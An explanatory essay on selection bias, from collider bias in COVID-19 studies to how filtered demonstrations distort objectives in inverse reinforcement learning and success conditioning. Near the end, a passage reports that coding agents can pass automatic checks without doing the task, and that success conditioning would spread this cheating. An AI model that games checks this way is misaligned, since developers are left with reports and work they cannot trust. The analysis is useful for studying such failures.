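Many traits can affect selection in a real data set. UK Biobank is a long-running health study of volunteers, and by April 2020 it had COVID-19 test data for 1,410 of its 486,967 participants. Griffith and colleagues compared participants with and without a test on 2,556 characteristics. They found that 811 (32%) differed, using a threshold meant to keep false positives to about 5% of the findings. The 811 included frailty, medicines, air pollution, diet, income and psychological measures. One of the strongest associations was with a genetic marker of ancestry, which complicates any comparison of infection rates between ethnic groups.

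An association between COVID-19 and any of the 811 traits could be wrong, because each trait is linked to testing and infection may be too, but this doesn't show that all 811 associations would be wrong.

Early in the pandemic, doctors wondered whether ACE inhibitors, a common type of blood-pressure drug, made COVID-19 infection more likely. Dooley and colleagues investigated this using data from a British app on which about 2.2 million people reported their health, medicines and symptoms. In an early version of the data, people on ACE inhibitors had more than four times the odds of reporting COVID-19 symptoms. In a later, larger version, they had about twice the odds, after adjustment for age, sex, weight, diabetes and heart disease. Among users who had taken a test, the drugs instead looked mildly protective, though the evidence for any association was weak.

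Griffith and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that selection differed between these groups. People on ACE inhibitors often have heart disease or diabetes, and may follow their health closely enough to join an app. People with symptoms may be more likely to keep logging them. But the sickest may be too ill to log anything, which would have the opposite effect. Dooley and colleagues calculated that selection of this kind could account for the whole association. The outcome had also changed from reported symptoms to a test result, so selection may not explain the entire reversal.

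Later studies did not support the concern raised by the app figures. *Risk of severe COVID-19 disease with ACE inhibitors and angiotensin receptor blockers* (2020) used the records of 8.28 million patients in England and found a 29% lower rate of diagnosed COVID-19 among people on ACE inhibitors. These patients had not volunteered through an app, but they counted as cases only if they tested positive, so access to testing could have affected this result too. *An umbrella review and meta‐analysis of renin–angiotensin system drugs use and COVID‐19* (2022) pooled many studies and found no significant effect on the risk of catching the virus. A doctor who had acted on the first app figures might have taken patients off a useful drug unnecessarily.

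Studying only people who caught the virus can also create false associations, a problem epidemiologists call index event bias. Infected people who lack one risk factor for infection tend to have others. If those others also make the illness worse, having the first factor will look protective. This bias could explain reports that ACE inhibitors protected infected patients from severe symptoms, but only if the drugs raised the risk of infection.

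### Predicting an outcome and changing it

An association created by selection can still be useful for prediction. In the testing example, someone who knows that a tested person is a health worker can correctly predict that the person's illness is probably mild. Griffith and colleagues point out that a model trained on tested people in London would also work on tested people in north-east England, provided the same things led people to get tested in both places.

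The model fails when the criteria for testing change. Once everyone can get a test, 10% of infected people in each group are severely ill, so occupation no longer predicts severe illness. A hospital could cause such a change itself by using the model to decide whom to test.

Even while the filter stays the same, it is wrong to read the association as causal. Becoming a nurse would not have made the illness milder for anyone in the test records. Collider bias is worse than an ordinary unrepresentative sample because it can make the estimate wrong even for the people in the study. The association reflects how they got into the sample rather than what the exposure did to them. By contrast, if a drug works best in young people and a study enrols mostly young people, its estimate may still be right for those enrolled.

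The same applies to an AI system trained on filtered records. Skill and luck both contribute to success, for example, so records of successes alone can give a false picture of how the two are related. As with the Amazon routes, a good score on a test set that passed through the same filter does not show that a system can rely on such associations to choose actions, or that a developer can rely on them to infer what people were trying to achieve.

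### Checking for a filter

The most direct check is to compare the sample with the population it came from, as in the UK Biobank analysis. This requires data on the people left out, and it can miss factors that nobody measured. It can also miss combinations of factors. For example, a sample might contain the right shares of smokers and old people but hardly any old smokers.

Researchers who know enough about the people left out can use each person's estimated chance of selection to weight the sample. UK Biobank has background data on participants who never had a test, so analysts could estimate that chance for every participant. But it lacked data on symptoms and on how readily people seek care, which were probably two of the main reasons people got tested. Zhao and colleagues' method calculates how much the result would change if the estimated weights were wrong by a given amount, but the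 analyst has to decide what amount is reasonable.

Hospital records usually contain nothing about people who stayed at home, but researchers can still calculate bounds, which are the most extreme answers consistent with an assumed strength of selection. Smith and VanderWeele instead calculate the weakest selection that could explain away a result. The result is safer if only implausibly strong selection could explain it away. Both methods depend on someone's judgement of what is plausible.

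Griffith and colleagues used a parameter search, which tries many possible ways people could be selected into the sample, to examine a French report that few COVID-19 patients smoked. They assumed that smoking had no effect on infection and fixed its effect on selection at 0.22, the gap between the 27% smoking rate in the population and the 5% rate in the sample. They then varied the baseline chance of selection, the effect of infection on that chance, and how infection and smoking combined, and calculated the odds ratio for each combination. In 40% of the combinations, selection alone at least doubled or halved the odds ratio. That share depends on which combinations they included, so it isn't the probability that the finding was false. The gap in smoking rates also isn't the same as a difference in people's chances of being in the sample, so the 40% is best taken as an illustration.

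Researchers can also look for signs of selection inside the sample. If a trait that cannot affect the outcome is associated with it anyway, or two traits that should be unrelated are correlated, selection may be responsible. This inference requires the researcher to be right that no real connection exists. Finding no such associations does not rule out selection acting on the variables of interest.

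The best remedy is to design the sample in advance, for instance by testing a random selection of the public whether or not they feel ill. Berkson recognized in 1946 that researchers could not easily repair hospital data without collecting data that would answer the question directly. A random list doesn't guarantee a random sample, because people can decline. Sackett cites a postal survey of American veterans in which 85% of non-smokers replied within 30 days, but only 67% of cigarette smokers did.

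### How large the bias is

Simulations can estimate the size of the bias. *Exploring the impact of selection bias in observational studies of COVID-19* (Millard, Fernández-Sanlés and colleagues, 2022) uses simulations to examine how much selection would distort the association between body mass index (BMI) and infection. The simulations are based on UK Biobank and on ALSPAC, a study of people born in south-west England in the early 1990s.

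ALSPAC had infection data for participants who answered a questionnaire, while UK Biobank took its data from national test and death records. More educated participants were more likely to have infection data in ALSPAC but less likely to have it in UK Biobank.

When BMI and infection each multiplied the chance of selection independently, the simulations showed almost no bias, as the formula predicts. Millard and colleagues then let the two interact to a degree they considered plausible. With a true odds ratio of 1, the average estimate was 1.05 in the ALSPAC simulations and 0.85 in those based on UK Biobank. With a more extreme interaction, the estimates were 1.14 and 0.78.

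Even the smaller errors matter when the effect is small. In the real UK Biobank data, the odds of testing positive were 1.09 times as high for each additional standard deviation of BMI. A bias that turns an odds ratio of 1 into 0.85 is larger than that association. If the plausible scenario is about right, selection masked part of a real link, and the true odds ratio would be nearer 1.28.

The usual confidence intervals did not account for selection bias. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of simulations. In the plausible scenario with no true effect, the intervals contained it in 85% of the ALSPAC simulations and 3% of the UK Biobank simulations, which had a larger bias and about twelve times as many people with infection data.

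Researchers sometimes avoid restricting the sample by counting everyone without a positive test as uninfected. In the real UK Biobank data, this raised the odds ratio from 1.09 to 1.26. But it misclassifies infected people who were never tested. In the simulations, it reduced the bias in some scenarios and increased it in others. In one case it produced an odds ratio of 1.17 when the true value was 1 and the ordinary comparison was correct.

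These biases are much smaller than the twofold distortions in the smoking search, partly because Millard and colleagues took their settings from real cohorts and published figures where they could. But the researchers modelled only the step that decided who had infection data. Only 5.5% of people invited to join UK Biobank had agreed, and ALSPAC had lost touch with many of its participants before the pandemic. That earlier selection could add to the bias or partly cancel it.

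## Theory: what an objective inferred from filtered demonstrations measures

Filtering can distort an objective inferred from demonstrations, just as it can distort an odds ratio in hospital records. For maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a common method, Bayes's rule gives the exact size of the distortion.

### From rewards to probabilities

Because many reward functions fit the same behaviour, any method needs a rule for choosing among them. The maximum-entropy method, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) sets out, describes each sequence by its features, such as the minutes a driver spends on a motorway. It considers only the probability distributions whose average features match those of the demonstrations, and picks the one that spreads probability most evenly. The result has a simple form:

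P(t) = exp(R(t)) / Z

Here t is a sequence of situations and actions, R(t) is its total reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. One extra unit of reward makes a sequence about 2.7 times as likely. Adding the same amount to every sequence's total reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, so demonstrations can reveal only differences in reward.

The formula describes people who try to do well but sometimes make mistakes. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) write it as exp(βR(t)), where β measures how closely a person follows the objective. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and as β grows their behavior approaches the optimum. The examples below set β to 1.

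### What a filter adds to the reward

Let s(t) be the probability that a record of sequence t is kept. Among the kept records, Bayes's rule gives:

P(t given S = 1) = P(t) × s(t) / P(S = 1) = exp(R(t) + log s(t)) / constant

This has the same form as the original model, with a different reward. A program that fits the model to the kept records will therefore infer:

inferred reward = R(t) + log s(t) + constant

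A filter that keeps every sequence with the same probability doesn't distort the inferred reward, because log s(t) becomes part of the constant. When β is 1, a sequence that is half as likely to be kept as another has an inferred reward that is 0.69 too low relative to the other's. If it is one hundredth as likely to be kept, the error is 4.6. In general, the error is log s(t) divided by β, so it is larger in units of reward when people's choices are more random.

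The derivation assumes that people choose sequences as the formula describes, that all the sequences begin in the same situation, and that each action has a fixed result (deterministic dynamics). It also assumes that the program treats the discarded sequences as things people could have done, and that it has plenty of data and a reward function flexible enough to represent log s(t).

Some filters meet that last requirement more easily than others. Most programs add up a reward for each step. If a driver passes ten dangerous junctions and has a 99% chance of surviving each, log s(t) is ten times log 0.99, so a small penalty at each junction reproduces it exactly. A filter on a year's total profit usually cannot be split into steps like this. The program then finds the closest fit and may penalize features that merely tend to accompany low profits.

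Economists have used a correction of the same form since 1978, when Daniel McFadden studied how people choose where to live. There were too many homes to model, so he kept the chosen home and a sample of the others. *Revisiting McFadden's correction factor for sampling of alternatives* (2021) uses Bayes's rule to show why this works if the analyst adds the log of a sampling probability to each option's utility (the economists' term for reward). *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026) notes that this correction depends only on the sampling procedure, which the researcher defines.

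*A Data Fusion Approach for Ride-sourcing Demand Estimation* (2022) applies a similar correction to selected records in a model of how people in Chicago choose between cars, public transport, taxis and ride-hailing. The researchers combined 12,593 trips from a household survey with 60,000 taxi and ride-hailing trips from city records. Taxis and ride-hailing made up about 3% of real trips but 83% of the combined sample. Car trips outnumbered solo ride-hailing trips by more than thirty to one in the city, but the sample had four solo ride-hailing trips for every car trip. Without correction, a model with one constant for each way of travelling would overstate the appeal of solo ride-hailing over the car by about 4.9 units. The researchers could correct for this because they had set the sampling rates themselves, which nobody does for an accidental filter, and because the survey gave them the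 true shares.

Such a filter can come from the inference software. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) applied inverse reinforcement learning to 5,581 lane changes on German motorways. The calculation failed on 2,302 (41%), which the researchers discarded. In 97% of the failures, a quantity connected with the driver's preference for speed was negative and at least ten times as large as its counterparts for other preferences. None of 100 randomly chosen successes had that pattern, so the failures were not random.

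The way people give demonstrations can also act as a filter. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers a person who watches a machine and demonstrates the task only after spotting a mistake. It rejects this arrangement, partly because looking only at cases where the person spotted a mistake may introduce selection bias. The person could even earn less reward on average than the machine.

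### Behaviour with no surviving records

If s(t) is zero, log s(t) is minus infinity, and the removed behaviour looks forbidden. In the earlier delivery example, the firm kept no record of careful driving on hard rounds, so a program trained on that log would infer that nothing could make a driver take care on those rounds.

Some methods deliberately infer constraints from behaviour missing from the demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry start with a known reward and look for hidden constraints, meaning situations or actions that people must avoid. Their algorithm identifies sequences that people would probably have chosen for their high reward but never did, then selects the constraint that rules out as much of this missing behaviour as possible without ruling out any demonstration. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the method as removing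 the absent sequences with large rewards.

Scobee and Sastry tested their constraint-inference algorithm on 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They first learned a reward from people crossing the empty space, then gave the algorithm the paths around the obstacle without including the obstacle itself in the data. It correctly inferred that something blocked the middle of the floor, but wrongly marked three other squares of the floor as blocked. If the floor had been clear and someone had deleted every recording of a person crossing the middle, the algorithm would have had the same data and reached the same conclusion.

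A behaviour's absence from the demonstrations is weak evidence that it was forbidden if people would hardly ever have chosen it anyway. In a simulated grid, the algorithm missed one forbidden diagonal move for this reason. It inferred false constraints more often when it had few demonstrations. The method also requires every demonstration to obey the constraint, so a single surviving record of someone crossing the middle of the floor would stop the algorithm from marking the squares on that path as blocked.

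### Drivers on a dangerous shortcut

Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between a main road and a shortcut. Half of those who take the shortcut crash, and the company logs only finished trips.

| | Main road | Shortcut | Shortcut's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trips | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| Logged trips | 800 | 100 | 11% |

The log-odds of taking the shortcut fall from ln(200/800), or −1.39, to ln(100/800), or −2.08. The change is ln 0.5, as derived for a choice when the filter keeps half its records.

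Chance now affects the outcome, so the dynamics are no longer deterministic. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that in this case the ordinary method is biased towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky results. Maximum causal entropy corrects this bias by making the probability of an action rise with the exponential of its expected value. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the two methods are identical when dynamics are deterministic.

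An appendix by Scobee and Sastry gives the corresponding formula for filtered records. They assume that people who supply demonstrations supply only those that avoided a forbidden state, such as a crash. The share of each action in the records is then its true share multiplied by its chance of avoiding that state, rescaled so that the shares add up to 1. For the shortcut this gives:

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.11

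The appendix also adjusts the apparent dynamics. In the selected records, no one crashes on the shortcut and every driver arrives. Scobee and Sastry stress that these formulas describe how behaviour looks in the selected records, not how the world works.

The crash cost a program infers from the log depends on where it gets its crash rate. Suppose the time saved on the shortcut is worth 1 unit and a crash costs C units, so the shortcut's expected value is 1 − 0.5C compared with the main road. The drivers' real choices imply that C is 4.8. If developers give the program the correct crash rate but only the logged choices, it infers that C is 6.2. It overestimates the drivers' aversion to crashing, and a car trained on that objective would be too cautious on every risky road.

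If the program also estimates the crash rate from the log, where all 100 shortcut trips ended safely, it infers that the shortcut is safe but drivers dislike it by 2.1 units. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) describes a method that estimates both from the same demonstrations, and it would be vulnerable to this error. A car trained on the result would avoid this shortcut. But its objective would include no penalty for crashing, so it would not discourage the car from taking a fast, dangerous road elsewhere.

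The second error is more serious in practice. Real crash rates are far below one half, and at a rate of 1% the first program overestimates C by only about 1 unit, which hardly matters if C is in the hundreds. The second program's data still contain no crashes, whatever the crash rate.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* gives evidence of that second error, because the researchers wrote the reward function by hand and only the predictions came from filtered logs. They took 200 scenes from a driving benchmark in which two driving systems proposed different paths and only one path succeeded. Choosing between the paths with predictions from Vista, which had missed most of the real collisions, scored 0.637. Predictions from the model trained partly on accident videos raised the score to 0.783, and always choosing the better path would have scored 0.959.

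### Traders with large gains

The survival filter made people look more cautious than they were, but a filter on outcomes can make them look reckless. Suppose 500 traders always gain 5% a year, while another 500 take a gamble with a 30% chance of gaining 50% and a 70% chance of losing 40%. The gamble loses 13% on average. A data company keeps only the records of traders whose gains reach some threshold.

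| Records kept | Steady traders | Gamblers | Gamblers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Gains of at least 4% | 500 | 150 | 23% |
| Gains of at least 20% | 0 | 150 | 100% |

With a threshold of 20%, every remaining trader gambled and gained 50%. Steady trading can never produce a gain that large, so it is missing from the records and looks forbidden. A program given the true odds would infer that traders love risk so much that they give up 18 percentage points of average return for it. If the program instead learned the odds from these records, it would infer only that traders like money and that this gamble always pays. In both cases, the program would then choose the gamble. Imitating only the successful records, known as success conditioning, would lead to the same choice.

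Lowering the threshold to 4% reverses the bias. All the steady traders now qualify but most gamblers do not, so gambling looks less popular than it is, by 1.2 units (ln 0.3 ≈ −1.2). The traders and their motives are the same in both cases. So we can't tell whether the inferred objective is too cautious or too bold just from knowing that the records were selected for success.

### Drivers with long service

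Companies often choose expert demonstrators by length of service. Suppose 1,000 people start work as drivers and half leave within five years. Half of the remaining 500 then start keeping a paper logbook, which doesn't affect their driving. Over the next five years, half of the drivers with logbooks and half of those without them leave, and the company calls the remaining 250 experts.

Among the experts, 125 (50%) kept a logbook, compared with 125 (17%) of the other 750 people. A program that learns what distinguishes experts from everyone else would give the logbook a reward of about 1.6 units, the log of an odds ratio of 5. The reward is positive only because people took up the logbook late, after five years of what epidemiologists would call immortal time. Starting the comparison in year five removes the effect, because 125 of the 250 people with a logbook became experts, and so did 125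 of the 250 without one.

A program that studies only the experts' current driving also misses how they drove while they were less skilled. New drivers might avoid crashes in their first years by leaving large gaps to the car in front, then shorten the gaps as their reactions improve. Records from year ten would contain only the short gaps. A system as clumsy as a new driver would learn a following distance that was unsafe for it.

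### Learning from failures and judging expertise

Most methods for learning from imperfect demonstrations deal with flaws in records that still exist. In 2016 Shiarlis and colleagues proposed learning from failed demonstrations as well as successful ones. According to *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), their method looks for a policy whose average features match those of the successes but not those of the failures. Someone must first label each demonstration as a success or a failure, and the reward must be a weighted sum of known features.

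This can help with the dangerous shortcut if the company still has records of the 100 crashes. All of them involved the shortcut, so the method would steer a car away from it. But the drivers who crashed made the same choice as the 100 who got through, so a program meant to learn what drivers wanted should count all 200 equally instead of treating half as examples of what to avoid. For the traders, adding the 350 gamblers who lost money would reveal the risk, but the 500 steady traders would still be missing because they neither lost money nor gained 20%.

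*How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (2026) trained a robot model on successes and failures together, then ranked the failures by a measure of difference taken from the model's attention mechanism. The researchers divided the ranked failures into three groups and retrained the model. They found that choosing failures that complement the successes mattered more than adding more failures. Choosing failures this way may improve the robot, but it also adds a new filter to the data.

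Another approach is to allow for differences in skill. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) notes that classical methods assume all demonstrations come from one uniformly expert source. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) points out that with several experts, developers must decide whom to imitate or how to combine them. Developers could give each person a separate β, or learn a reward that agrees with a ranking of the demonstrations. Other methods can identify a few poor demonstrations without labels if most of the demonstrations are expert.

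None of this would reveal that the traders had been filtered. The 150 remaining gamblers all made the same choice, so they would look like highly consistent experts, and ranking them by profit could not separate them. The data would also contain no majority of better traders to contradict them.

### Gaps inside a record

Several methods address missing data, but only gaps within a demonstration. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data* (Mai, Low and colleagues, 2019) considers trips on which a vehicle loses its GPS signal. Its method calculates the probability of getting from the last recorded point to the next one by any path, and on real taxi trips it did better than ignoring the gaps. The method needs a recorded point on each side of the gap, so it can't account for a trip that the company deleted.

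A record can also omit something the person knew. In *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) imagine drones filming a motorway from above, without sound. A driver hears another car's horn and responds perfectly, earning a reward of 1. A program that applies standard inverse reinforcement learning to the silent film earns only 0.5 on average. Ruan and colleagues use a diagram of what causes what to work out when a program can still match the expert's performance.

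Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to measure how much such information is missing. Suppose doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest, but the records omit blood pressure. A standard method might infer that B is better and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time. Benac and colleagues instead assume that the doctors are nearly optimal. They fit one reward function to all the records, then find the smallest adjustment for each patient that makes the decisions it doesn't explain look right. A large adjustment suggests that the records lack something important.

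In simulated navigation tasks, the average adjustment was 1.2 when one hidden yes-or-no fact controlled a single decision and 2.7 when two independent facts controlled two decisions. On real intensive-care records, the average adjustment fell from 13.7 when the program was given only the time to 5.6 when it was given every recorded variable. These results support using the adjustment to measure information missing from the existing records, but it cannot measure how many records are missing. With the 20% threshold, every remaining trader made the same choice, so the method would need no adjustment even though 850 of the 1,000 traders are absent.

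Of these works, only Scobee and Sastry's appendix models how a filter changes the mix of demonstrations. It covers only filters that remove sequences reaching a forbidden state, and it requires the probability of reaching that state. If the crash rate were known to be one half, an analyst could recover the original 200 shortcut trips by counting each logged one twice, a method called inverse probability weighting.

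### How far a wrong model can mislead

A program that ignores a filter has a slightly wrong model of how people produced the data. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how much harm a wrong model can do. It studies biased behaviour rather than selected records, but its results also apply to a filter.

Hong and colleagues first show that when actions vary continuously, as a steering angle does, a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the model while the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half the largest possible value. The proof makes the person's behaviour differ from the model at exactly the actions in the data, which the researchers consider unlikely in practice.

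The second result gives a limit on the average error:

expected squared error in reward ≤ (2 / c) × divergence

The divergence measures how far the person's choice probabilities are from the model's. The constant c measures how sharply the probabilities respond to a change in reward, and it must be positive for the result to hold. Hong and colleagues tested the relationship in simulations and with data from 10 people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The error in the inferred reward shrank steadily as the model came closer to how people played.

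For the drivers, the divergence between the logged choices and the real ones is only 0.028. With c at about 0.1, which suits choices in this range, the squared error can be at most 0.57, and it is actually 0.48. So a divergence this small can accompany an error large enough to halve the apparent odds of taking the shortcut.

The limit fails for the traders with a 20% threshold, where the divergence is a modest 0.69 but the inferred preference for gambling is infinite. The records would contain only gamblers whatever the traders' real preferences, so c is zero. Hong and colleagues' reassuring result therefore holds when a filter makes a behaviour rarer, but not when it removes the behaviour completely.

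### What a correction for selection needs

The economist James Heckman developed the best-known correction for selected data in the 1970s. A standard example is wages, which researchers can observe only for people who have jobs. Heckman's model has two equations:

wage = a + b × x + u, observed only if c + d × z + v > 0

Here x and z are things the researcher knows about each person, such as schooling, and u and v are everything else. If u and v are correlated, people with jobs have unusual values of u, and an ordinary analysis estimates b incorrectly. Heckman's method estimates each person's chance of having a job, uses that chance to calculate the average u expected among similar people with jobs, and includes that average in the wage equation.

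This requires information about the people without jobs and an assumption about how u and v vary together, usually that they are jointly normal. In practice, z must also include a variable that affects whether a person has a job but not the wage. Without such a variable, the correction depends entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution.

A delivery company could meet the last requirement by randomly fitting half its vans with devices that send data continuously, while the others upload only at the end of a trip. The device would affect which trips reach the log but not which road the driver takes. The log would show 20% of drivers using the shortcut in the first group and 11% in the second, which would reveal the filter and its size. *Using Instruments for Selection to Adjust for Selection Bias in Mendelian Randomization* (2022) describes a related method for yes-or-no outcomes. The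 method typically assumes that the gap in the outcome's log-odds between observed and unobserved people does not depend on the factor used to correct for selection.

Without outside information, an analyst can ask which parts of an objective are recoverable, meaning that the selected records and some knowledge of the filter determine them. If a record's chance of being kept depends on the situation but not on the action, the selected records still give the correct share of people choosing each action in that situation. For example, a recorder that sometimes fails in tunnels loses trips without changing how often drivers in tunnels appear to brake.

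If filtering depends on the action, some information may still be recoverable. Suppose rain reduces the number of drivers who take the shortcut from 200 in 1,000 to 100 in 1,000.

| Shortcut trips and main-road trips | Dry | Rain | Odds ratio, rain against dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trips | 200 and 800 | 100 and 900 | 0.44 |
| Logged, if half crash in any weather | 100 and 800 | 50 and 900 | 0.44 |
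| Logged, if half crash when dry and 80% in rain | 100 and 800 | 20 and 900 | 0.18 |

When the crash rate is the same in all weather, the log gives a wrong estimate of how popular the shortcut is but the right odds ratio for rain. *The Directions of Selection Bias* (2016) gives the general rule that selection doesn't change an odds ratio if it depends on only one of the two variables. Medical researchers rely on this in case-control studies, which deliberately include a high proportion of sick people, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains.

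*The role of the geometric mean in case-control studies* (2022) points out that filtering does not preserve differences in percentages in the same way. Rain reduces the shortcut's true share by 10 percentage points, but its share in the log falls by about 6.

When rain also makes crashes more likely, the odds ratio is wrong too, and drivers look far more reluctant to take the shortcut in the wet than they are. *Doubly Robust Proximal Causal Inference under Confounded Outcome-Dependent Sampling* (2022) explains that when there are hidden factors, the odds ratio is generally impossible to determine from selected data without further assumptions, including one about how selection works. Even without hidden factors, the log of finished trips is not enough to determine the odds ratio, because its 20 shortcut trips in the rain could come from 100 drivers with an 80% crash rate or from 40 drivers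 with a 50% crash rate.

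## Theory and simulation: what happens when only successes are imitated

A filter that misrepresents what people want can still help a system learn what works. In the earlier example, half the drivers who took a shortcut crashed, so the log of finished trips made drivers look more wary of it than they were. But a system that copied the log would take the shortcut on 11% of trips, compared with the drivers' 20%, and would finish 94% of its trips, compared with their 90%.

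Imitating only successes is called success conditioning, and developers use it under several names. In rejection sampling, a language model produces many answers and developers train it further on the ones that scored well. STaR, a method for teaching reasoning, trains a model on its own explanations that led to the right answer. Some robots learn from attempts that an automatic detector marked as successful.

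Imitating only successes doesn't involve estimating how good each action is, so it was unclear what problem the method solved, if any. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) proved that the method never lowers the success rate when done exactly, and worked out how much it helps.

### What the guarantee promises

In any one situation, Bayes's rule gives the new policy:

π₊(a) = π₀(a) × Q(a) / V

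Here π₀(a) is the fraction of the time the original policy took action a, and π₊(a) is that action's share among successful sequences. Q(a) is the chance of success after taking action a, and V is the chance of success averaged over the original policy's actions. Actions that succeed more often than average gain share, and those that succeed less often lose it.

Russo's main result is that three quantities are equal in every situation. One is the relative one-step improvement, the proportional rise in the chance of success if the system uses the new policy for this decision and the original policy for every later one. Another is the size of the policy change, measured by the chi-squared divergence:

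policy change = average over π₀ of (π₊(a) / π₀(a) − 1)²

The last is action-influence, which measures how much the choice of action affects the chance of success:

action-influence = (standard deviation of Q(a) / V)²

The proof starts from the fact that π₊(a) / π₀(a) equals Q(a) / V. The policy change is therefore the average of (Q(a) / V − 1)², which is the variance of Q divided by V², or action-influence. The new policy's chance of success is the average of Q² divided by V, so its proportional gain over V also equals action-influence. For the drivers, all three quantities are 0.049, and 90% × 1.049 gives the 94% above. In a task with many decisions, the total improvement from any situation is at least this large, because later decisions improve too.

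The gain can be tiny. Russo gives the example of a two-armed bandit, a choice between two options with uncertain payoffs, where one arm succeeds with probability 0.495 and the other with 0.505. A policy that picks each arm half the time succeeds with probability 0.5. Of its successes, 49.5% come from the worse arm and 50.5% from the better one, so the new policy picks the arms in those proportions and succeeds with probability 0.50005. That gain of 0.00005 is 0.0001 of the original rate, which matches the action-influence of (0.005 / 0.5)². Always picking the better arm would give 0.505, so success conditioning closes only 1% of the gap. If the arms had succeeded 10% and 90% of the time, one round would have raised the success rate from 50% to 82%.

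A developer could repeat the process by collecting new runs from the improved policy and filtering those. In the two-armed example, each round multiplies the odds of picking the better arm by about 1.02, so the policy would pick that arm 99% of the time after about 230 rounds.

Success conditioning is also slow to take up rare actions. An action's share is multiplied by Q(a) / V, which can't exceed 1 / V. If half of all runs succeed, no action can more than double its share, so an excellent move that 1% of people make reaches 2% at most. A move that nobody made stays at zero. Russo shows that the method finds the largest immediate improvement available within a limit on how much the policy may change, and that the data determine this limit. In a standard method such as TRPO, the developer chooses it.

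This caution makes it easy to tell when the method has failed, because a policy that has barely changed won't have improved much. Developers can measure the change by comparing the two policies on records they already have, without running new trials. But they need the original policy for this, and therefore the records of failed trips. If someone deleted those records before the developers received the log, they have only π₊ and nothing to compare it with.

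### Luck in successful records

Every trip in the drivers' log finished, but a system that copies the log finishes only 94% of its trips. The logged drivers who took the shortcut were lucky not to crash. The system copies their choice of road and will crash on half of its shortcut trips.

The filter selects for luck because it keeps runs for good outcomes as well as good decisions. Russo distinguishes the situations that successful runs passed through from those that a policy trained on these runs will meet. In the log, 11% of trips reach the far end of the shortcut, but the imitator will reach it on less than 6% of its trips.

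This does not break the guarantee, which already allows for chance: taking the shortcut still becomes less common because it succeeds less often. But the guarantee describes an exact copy of π₊, and a trained model is only an approximation. Russo limits the cost of the approximation as follows:

difference in success rate ≤ √(M × Δ / 2)

Δ is the model's error in predicting the actions in successful runs, minus the error that π₊ itself would make. M is the largest ratio, over all situations, between how often successful runs reach a situation and how often the imitator will reach it. If drivers still had a turn to make at the far end of the shortcut, M would be 2, which would raise the limit by 41%.

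The records may also contain little about what to do after bad luck. Suppose some drivers skid on the shortcut, and only one in a hundred of them recovers and finishes the trip. Russo assumes that every situation leaves some chance of success, however small, so in theory the drivers who recover show what to do. But a log of ordinary size may contain no such drivers, and a model trained on it then has to extrapolate from other situations.

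The luck problem disappears when the environment is deterministic, as it is in text generation. When a language model picks its next word or word fragment, the program adds it to the text, so repeating the same choices produces the same answer and M is 1. A lucky guess at a multiple-choice question would still be right if the model repeated it for that question, although a habit of guessing would not help with new ones. The case is less clear for a model that runs commands on a computer, since a download can fail or a server can respond late.

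### When the test of success is a stand-in

The guarantee covers only whatever the developer counts as success. Success conditioning needs a yes-or-no label, but many tasks produce a score. Russo describes converting scores to labels by scaling them from 0 to 1 and keeping each run as a success with a probability equal to its score. A run that scored 0.7 has a 70% chance of counting as a success, and a policy that raises the success rate also raises the average score.

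A more common approach is return thresholding, which keeps every run whose score, or return, exceeds some cut-off. The cut-off makes success a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. Russo calculates how the proxy changes the one-step improvement in the real score:

improvement with proxy / improvement with real score = √(proxy's action-influence / real action-influence) × alignment

Alignment is the correlation across actions between how much each action improves the proxy and how much it improves the real score. A proxy can therefore work better than the real score if it separates good actions from bad ones more sharply. If alignment is negative, the proxy makes the policy worse.

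Russo's simulation has 100 arms, which the original policy picks equally often. One arm has an average reward of 0.9, and its rewards are usually close to that. The other 99 average 0.5, but their rewards tend to fall near 0 or near 1. The table below uses a slightly simpler version, in which those 99 arms all have the same spread, taken from the middle of Russo's range.

| Runs kept | Special arm's runs kept | Ordinary arm's runs kept | Special arm's share after imitation | Average reward after imitation |
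|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| In proportion to reward | 90% | 50% | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Reward above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Reward above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.2% | 0.501 |

A threshold of 0.8 works well because the special arm nearly always clears it and the others usually don't. At 0.99 the order reverses, because the special arm is reliably good but hardly ever scores that high, while an ordinary arm does about one time in sixteen. The filter then selects more volatile arms, and the imitator does worse than if it had copied every run. The same reversal appears among the traders whose records survived only if they gained 20%.

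Text generation avoids the problem of luck, but it still has the proxy problem. A model can give the right answer for a bad reason, or get a high rating from a person who missed an error. Agents that write and run code usually have to pass an automatic check, and they can sometimes pass it without doing the task. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that work through a computer's command line, cites an audit which found that 16% of tasks across five benchmarks were open to this kind of cheating. Success conditioning would make cheating more common on those tasks, because cheating passes the developer's test.

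### Asking for a high reward in a game of chance

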